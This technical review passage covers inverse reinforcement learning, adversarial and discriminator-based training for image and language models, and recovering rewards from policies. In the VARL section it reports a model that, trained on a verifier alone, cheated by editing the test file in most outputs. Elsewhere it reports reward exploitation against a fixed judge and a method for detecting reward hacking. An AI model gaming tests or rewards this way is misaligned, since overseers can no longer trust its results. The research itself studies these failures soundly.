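If AIRL's final f is log π_E, one could estimate π_E by ordinary classification and then solve for the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* does this with a method called GenPQR. By the theorem of Cao and colleagues, the policy determines the reward only up to one unknown number per state, so the user must supply one more fact per state. In GenPQR, this is a weighted average of the rewards in each state, Σ_a μ(a | s) r(s, a) = b(s), with known weights μ and averages b. Putting all the weight on one action fixes that action's reward, making it the anchor action that economists use. Equal weights with b = 0 mean that the rewards in each state average to zero.

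GenPQR first estimates log π and then solves a linear equation for Q:

Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − b(s) + γE[Σ_a′ μ(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)]

This is the standard problem of predicting the total future reward of a fixed policy μ, and repeated regression on recorded transitions can solve it. The reward is then Q(s, a), minus the μ-weighted average of Q in state s, plus b(s). The reward may depend on the action, and the transitions may be random.

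The paper compares GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns the values only from transitions where the demonstrator took the anchor action. Both methods used the same policy estimate on a simulated problem with deterministic transitions.

| Demonstrations | Anchor action | Squared error, DeepPQR | Squared error, GenPQR | Correlation, DeepPQR | Correlation, GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
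| 200 | Rare | 2.60 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | Rare | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 2,500 | Common | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR is largest when the anchor action is rare, because GenPQR learns from all transitions. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. In all these tests, the anchor action's reward was known and correct. With real data, a wrong value for that reward would lead to a wrong reward function that fits the behaviour equally well. The error bound also grows as the demonstrator becomes more deterministic, since the logarithms of small probabilities are hard to estimate.

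The loop-free method starts from a diffusion policy's score, which gives Q up to an unknown offset in each state. It sets the value of terminal states to zero and chooses the other offsets mainly by minimizing the squared implied rewards, Q(s, a) − γV(s′). This selects one of the many rewards that fit, but the preference for small rewards isn't based on evidence about the demonstrator. The choice still worked well on the six tasks, where the recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, compared with 0.66 for AIRL. Performance fell when the researchers removed the offsets. On a simulated kitchen task, the method took 1.87 hours, including training the diffusion policy, compared with 9.55 for AIRL.

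The adversarial game therefore adds no information about the reward once it has converged, but it gives a better estimate of the expert's policy when demonstrations are scarce. If log π is the reward, every state has a soft value of zero, including states the expert never visits, so an agent that has drifted away from the demonstrations has no incentive to return. A policy trained with a cloned policy's log-probabilities as its reward reproduces the clone, including its compounding errors. In AIRL, the state-visit term lowers the score of states that the policy visits more often than the expert does, which pushes the policy back towards the demonstrated behaviour. AIRL has to run the policy in the environment to do this, whereas GenPQR and the loop-free method can work entirely from recorded data.

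The two approaches can also be combined. In the comparison with DeepPQR, both methods took their policy estimate from AIRL. GenPQR kept AIRL's policy, discarded its reward, and solved for a new one using the known anchor action. Kang notes that in deterministic environments one can also add an anchor action to AIRL's final f and recover rewards that depend on actions.

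## Does the equivalence carry over to image and language models?

The proof of the equivalence works for any kind of sample, so it also gives a way to train energy-based models of images or text. Finn and colleagues proposed training autoregressive and invertible generators the same way, hoping for more stable training, better generators and wider use on discrete data such as language.

They also pointed out that SeqGAN, a text generator from 2016, could have given its discriminator the generator's density, which was computable and already used for maximum-likelihood pretraining, but did not. An image method from 2025 builds the density into its discriminator, but four recent adversarial methods for language models still leave it out.

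### A generative model as its own discriminator

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (DDO), start from an image model that has already learned by maximum likelihood. They freeze one copy as a reference, with density p_ref, and continue training another copy, with density p_θ. The discriminator compares real images with images from the reference:

D_θ(x) = σ(log p_θ(x) − log p_ref(x)) = p_θ(x) / (p_θ(x) + p_ref(x))

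This is the structured discriminator with q = p_ref and a normalised model p_θ in place of exp(−E_θ(x))/Z. The bias disappears because a normalised model needs no Z. There is no separate discriminator network, so training the discriminator changes the image model directly. With unlimited capacity, the best p_θ is the data density p.

After a round of training, DDO uses the improved model as the new reference. The model inside the discriminator can generate samples itself, so copying it makes q equal to p_θ at once. Barde and colleagues' ASAF does the same with policies. In GAN-GCL, the generator instead approaches the energy-based model gradually, by reducing a KL divergence.

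In DDO, as in ASAF, the first gradient step of each round is half the likelihood gradient. Updating the reference after every step would therefore make DDO the same as maximum likelihood with a smaller learning rate. Any advantage over maximum likelihood must arise later in the round, once the trained model differs from the reference.

### Overshooting the data

The log-likelihood of an image can reach magnitudes of about 1,000, which saturates the sigmoid, as it does with long trajectories. Zheng and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by a factor β, typically between 0.01 and 0.1, and give the generated images a weight α in the loss. This changes the optimum. For a suitable α, it becomes

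p_θ(x) ∝ p(x) · (p(x)/p_ref(x))^(1/β − 1)

which exaggerates the difference between the data and the reference. Take the earlier trajectories A, B and C, with data probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With β = ½, the optimum is about 0.69, 0.22 and 0.10. With β = 0.02, it gives A more than 99.99% of the probability.

In practice, training stops long before this point and a new round begins. But the theorem that the discriminator recovers the data density no longer applies to the version Zheng and colleagues used in their experiments. They note that the formula resembles guidance, a common way to sharpen image samples by exaggerating the difference between a good model and a worse one. In autoguidance, for example, the worse model is a smaller or less trained version of the good one.

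Diffusion models need a further approximation, because calculating their exact density takes a lot of computation. Zheng and colleagues replace the log-ratio with the difference between the two models' denoising errors, averaged over noise levels. To save computation, they evaluate the loss at one random noise level per image, so training minimises an upper bound on the approximate loss.

### Image results

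The table shows the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better. EDM and EDM2 are diffusion models, and VAR is an autoregressive model that generates an image as a series of discrete tokens.

| Images | Model | FID before DDO | FID after DDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with class labels | EDM | 1.85 | 1.30 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | EDM2-S | 1.60 | 0.97 |
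| ImageNet, 512 × 512 | EDM2-L | 1.96 | 1.26 |
| ImageNet, 256 × 256 | VAR-d30 | 4.74 | 1.79 |
| ImageNet, 256 × 256, with guidance | VAR-d30 | 1.92 | 1.73 |

The fourth row overstates the gain because VAR normally avoids unlikely tokens when generating images. With that restriction, the original model scores 2.17 without guidance. The diffusion models went through dozens of rounds of DDO and VAR through two, with each round taking less than 1% of the pretraining iterations. On CIFAR-10, further maximum-likelihood training did not improve the original model.

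These results support Finn and colleagues' conjecture that adversarial training can improve a generator even when its density is available. They are weaker evidence for the reason Finn and colleagues gave, that a flexible energy function can guide a less flexible generator, because DDO uses one network as both. Some of the gain may come from the overshoot, since guidance also lowers the FID. Zheng and colleagues also keep the best-performing model from each round, so if they judge performance by FID, the rounds are partly a search for a low FID.

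### Do the assumptions hold for text?

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025), a state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and an action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic and there is usually no discounting, so the luck and discounting terms that can separate the recovered function from the total reward vanish. The exact probability of a response is also easy to compute.

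The density becomes harder to compute when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the demonstrations contain only final answers, the discriminator needs the probability of the answer alone. This is a sum over every reasoning trace that could have led to it:

π(a | x) = Σ_z π(a, z | x)

where x is the prompt, z the reasoning and a the answer. As Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) point out in *Escaping the Verifier*, there are far too many traces to add up. The reasoning thus has the same effect as the random input of an ordinary GAN generator.

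Response length causes a different problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^n responses of n tokens. If length is unlimited, Z is finite only if the reward falls by more than about log 50,000 ≈ 10.8 per additional token on average. A reward that measured only the quality of a response would therefore not define a probability distribution.

Researchers therefore usually describe the data relative to a reference model, such as the language model before training on the task:

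p(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here y is the response, and β is now a temperature. This formula also describes the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference. If the reward is the same for every response, the formula reduces to the reference model, so it does not favour long responses merely because there are more of them.

### One bias is not enough

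The partition function now depends on the prompt:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Substituting this model of the data into the structured discriminator, with π as the current policy, gives the log-odds

r(x, y)/β + log π_ref(y | x) − log π(y | x) − log Z(x)

When every episode starts in the same state, log Z is one number, and a single bias can represent it. But each prompt is a different starting state with its own value of log Z(x). A network that receives the prompt can still classify perfectly by learning r(x, y)/β − log Z(x). The data do not determine the two terms separately, because adding any function of the prompt to r/β adds the same function to log Z and leaves the difference unchanged.

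Suppose two prompts each have a good and a bad response, which the reference model produces equally often, and β = 1. The rewards are 1 and 0 for the first prompt and 11 and 10 for the second, so log Z is 0.62 and 10.62 respectively. For both prompts, the demonstrator gives the good response 73% of the time and the discriminator learns values of 0.38 and −0.62, so the difference of 10 in reward between the prompts cannot be recovered from the data.

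The missing offset does not affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt. It also has no effect in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in language-model training. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts their average reward, which removes any term that depends only on the prompt. But the offset matters when scores are compared across prompts.

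A normalised model, like the one in DDO, automatically accounts for Z(x) because its probabilities add up to one for every prompt. Its log-ratio to the reference is r/β − log Z(x).

While the policy is still the reference model, log π_ref and log π cancel in the formula, so even a plain discriminator learns r/β − log Z(x) without the density. Once the policy starts to train, the two terms no longer cancel.

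### Four critics without the policy's density

Four recent methods use GRPO to train a language model against a learned critic, and none gives the critic the policy's density. The equivalence is therefore no reason to interpret any of these critics as the demonstrator's reward, even if the policy performs well.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a classifier that scores the tokens of a reasoning trace. Their method, R-AIRL, uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward but omits the log π term that AIRL subtracts. The positive examples include policy traces that reach the same answer as the expert, and the negative examples include expert traces with inserted errors, so the classifier doesn't simply separate expert text from policy text.

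On questions with one correct answer, these answer-agreement labels come close to a check for correctness. In a test with a smaller model, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 56% with the labels and 31% without them. R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the demonstrations, in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, counting the best of three versions in each case.

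Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, starts from the tilted reference model above. The likelihood gradient for the reward compares expert answers with answers from the policy that is optimal for the current reward. RARO instead uses answers from the current policy, without importance weights, as Kim and Bengio did with images. The final algorithm moves further from this derivation, because its critic compares an expert answer with a policy answer to the same question and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic doesn't score individual answers, so it doesn't provide a reward function r(x, y).

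Reinforced adversarial learning (RAL) is the simplest of the four. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate language model to judge whether an answer comes from the reference samples or from the policy. The judge's probability is the policy's only reward, apart from a format check. The judge receives the question and the final answer, but not the reasoning.

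The table compares these three methods with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning from a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Countdown tasks require combining given numbers to reach a target.

| Method | Task | Fine-tuning | Learned critic | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-AIRL | School mathematics (Qwen2.5-7B) | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| R-AIRL | Mixed exam questions (Llama3.1-8B) | 47.2% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
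| RARO | Countdown | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| RARO | Harder mathematics | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| RAL | Four-digit multiplication | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| RAL | Countdown, written as code | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| RAL | Molecular formulas | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

RAL scored slightly higher than the verifier baselines on multiplication and Countdown, but Bou and colleagues trained it for longer, so these results do not show that a judge is better than a verifier. On molecular formulas, plain fine-tuning beat both RAL and the verifier baselines. Larger judges generally worked better, and the best Countdown result required a judge with 32 billion parameters.

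Some of the tasks have no verifier. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with RARO wrote poems that GPT-5 preferred to an expert's 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% when the model was fine-tuned instead. Bou and colleagues used RAL to train a model to write abstracts for grant proposals. Human experts, shown a real and a generated abstract, mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time. The rate was 44% for the same model before training and 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the commercial models they tested.

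The fourth method, VARL, comes from *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026). It multiplies a verifier's reward by a plain discriminator's probability that the output came from the demonstrations, so incorrect outputs get no reward. Accuracy at fixing bugs rose from 50% to 65%, while the edits stayed about as small as human ones. Without the discriminator, the policy tended to rewrite the whole program. A language-model judge preferred 22% of the generated stories to human stories, up from 2%.

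Damani and colleagues also tested a task in which the model could cheat by editing the test file. When trained with reinforcement learning on the verifier alone, the model cheated in more than 96% of outputs, even with a KL penalty. With VARL, it cheated in 1%, although a tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating.

VARL's discriminator often receives only selected features of an output, such as a summary of the story. Using the structured form would then require computing the probability of the summary, which is another sum over a vast number of texts.

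Critics like these may still retain a little information about a reward. If the policy maximises D minus λ times its KL divergence from an initial model π₀, then at equilibrium D equals λ log(π/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt. As with the entropy weight in GAIL, the signal shrinks with λ. Damani and colleagues used a weight of 0.001 for stories. With this λ, if training has made one response ten times more likely relative to another, their values of D differ by only 0.0023.

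### When a plain critic acts as a verifier

Leaving out the density matters least when each question has one correct answer. If the demonstrations always give that answer, the best plain discriminator outputs 0 for every wrong answer and 1/(1 + π(a | x)) for the right one, which is 0.53 when the policy is right 90% of the time. The discriminator therefore ranks the right answer first at every stage of training, although its reward for that answer falls from 1 towards ½ as the policy improves.

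This can explain why, in Bou and colleagues' multiplication experiment, the judge's accuracy fell almost to chance as the policy improved, yet its scores remained correlated with how close the answers were to the correct product. By then, most generated answers were identical to the reference answers, so no judge could tell them apart, but the judge could still detect the remaining mistakes.

Poems and grant abstracts have many acceptable versions, so the best discriminator's score for a good poem depends on how often the policy writes similar ones. This helps keep the outputs varied, because any pattern the policy overuses becomes a sign of generated text, but the score no longer measures quality alone. Cai and colleagues report that their critic may favour vastly different answers at different points in training, and that the rewards of both the policy and the critic oscillated on the poetry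 task.

### Response length

A discriminator can also rely on length instead of quality. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator full stories, it relied heavily on length, the length of the policy's stories oscillated widely during training, and the verifier reward was lower. Training was more stable when they gave the discriminator short descriptions of plot, style and tone.

In RARO, responses to mathematics problems grew steadily longer as accuracy improved. The critic receives only the answers, so the responses probably grew because of added reasoning, not padding to influence the critic. On Countdown, RARO's accuracy rose from 33.1% with a limit of 256 reasoning tokens to 61.3% with 4,096, while fine-tuning stayed at about 41% whatever the limit.

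Fanconi and colleagues averaged the reward over the tokens of a trace, so that a longer trace does not get a higher reward just for having more tokens. They also compared scoring every token, every fifteenth token and only the last one. Scoring only the last token worked best in seven of nine cases, and scoring every token was often unstable. Scoring single steps helped in the robotics results, but here every token gets the label of the whole trace, so the correct early steps of a failed solution count as negative examples.

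### Using a critic after training

Both R-AIRL and RARO can use the critic to choose among several answers from the trained policy. With R-AIRL, picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain was 17.4 percentage points, for a policy that had reached only 38.4% accuracy. Critics from other benchmarks and models also helped choose among a fine-tuned model's answers, with gains of 1.9 to 13.0 points. RARO runs a knockout tournament in which the critic compares pairs of answers. With 16 answers, accuracy on the harder mathematics problems rose from 41.3% to 53.6% for the smallest model.

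Fanconi and colleagues also inserted errors into correct solutions and checked where the reward dropped most sharply. The sharpest drop came within seven tokens of the error in up to 86.1% of cases, about 30 percentage points above chance. The inserted errors were wrong numbers and operators, similar to the ones the critic had seen in training.

Choosing among a policy's own answers is an easier test of a critic than training a new policy, because training can find unusual outputs that the critic wrongly scores highly. Bou and colleagues used a fixed judge, training a policy to write research abstracts that Claude Haiku 4.5 would mistake for real ones. The reward kept rising, but 125 of 128 abstracts ended up being about microplastics in Pacific oysters. Haiku was an off-the-shelf model, so the experiment does not test whether a critic taken from finished adversarial training would fail in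 the same way.

### Rewards from two language models

If a reward is a log-ratio of two densities, one can also obtain it without an adversarial game. Li and colleagues start from a fine-tuned model π_SFT and use its log-probability for each token, log π_SFT(a | s), which is a shaped reward if the model is soft-optimal. As discussed earlier for cloned policies, maximising this reward plus entropy only reproduces the fine-tuned model. Without the entropy term, the reward favours short responses, because log-probabilities are never positive and every extra token can only lower the total. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability under π_half, a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

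r̂(s, a) = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

This difference can be positive or negative, so short responses no longer have an automatic advantage. In one example, the researchers changed a multiplier in a worked solution from 1.2 to 2.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward. Training on r̂ gave four pretrained models better results on instruction-following benchmarks than fine-tuning did with the same demonstrations.

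The sum of r̂ over a response has the same form as the log-odds in DDO, with the fine-tuned model in place of p_θ and the halfway copy as the reference. If a KL penalty of weight λ keeps the new policy close to the fine-tuned model, the optimal policy is proportional to π_SFT · (π_SFT/π_half)^(1/λ). This is the formula for autoguidance with a less trained model. The improvement may therefore come from exaggerating what the model learned in the second half of fine-tuning, rather than recovering what the demonstrators valued.

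*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the reward behind a language model already trained on human preferences. The aim is to find out whether the model exploits flaws in its reward, for example by writing longer answers. The method assumes that the trained model π_E is a tilted version of the original model π₀, with the prompt-dependent Z(x) above. A network R_θ receives several responses to the same prompt, one from π_E and the rest from π₀, and has to identify the one from π_E.

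The probability that response i came from the trained model is proportional to π_E(y_i | x)/π₀(y_i | x), which equals exp(r(x, y_i)/β)/Z(x). Since Z(x) is the same for every response to the prompt, it cancels, and the probability becomes

exp(R_θ(x, y_i)) / Σ_j exp(R_θ(x, y_j))

with R_θ = r/β at the optimum, up to a function of the prompt. No density has to be computed. The four adversarial critics don't compute one either, but here the comparison samples come from the reference model itself, so the density cancels exactly.

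Beigi and colleagues compared their reconstructed reward with the reward model used in training, and the correlation was at least 0.89 in every configuration. New policies trained on the reconstructed reward won between 48% and 52% of their comparisons with the original trained model. Training new policies is a stronger test of whether a reward can be reused than choosing among existing answers. However, the setting is unusually favourable because the demonstrator was a language model trained to maximise a reward under a KL penalty. The Boltzmann assumption therefore follows from the demonstrator's training objective, provided that training came close to the optimum, but it is not guaranteed for human writers.
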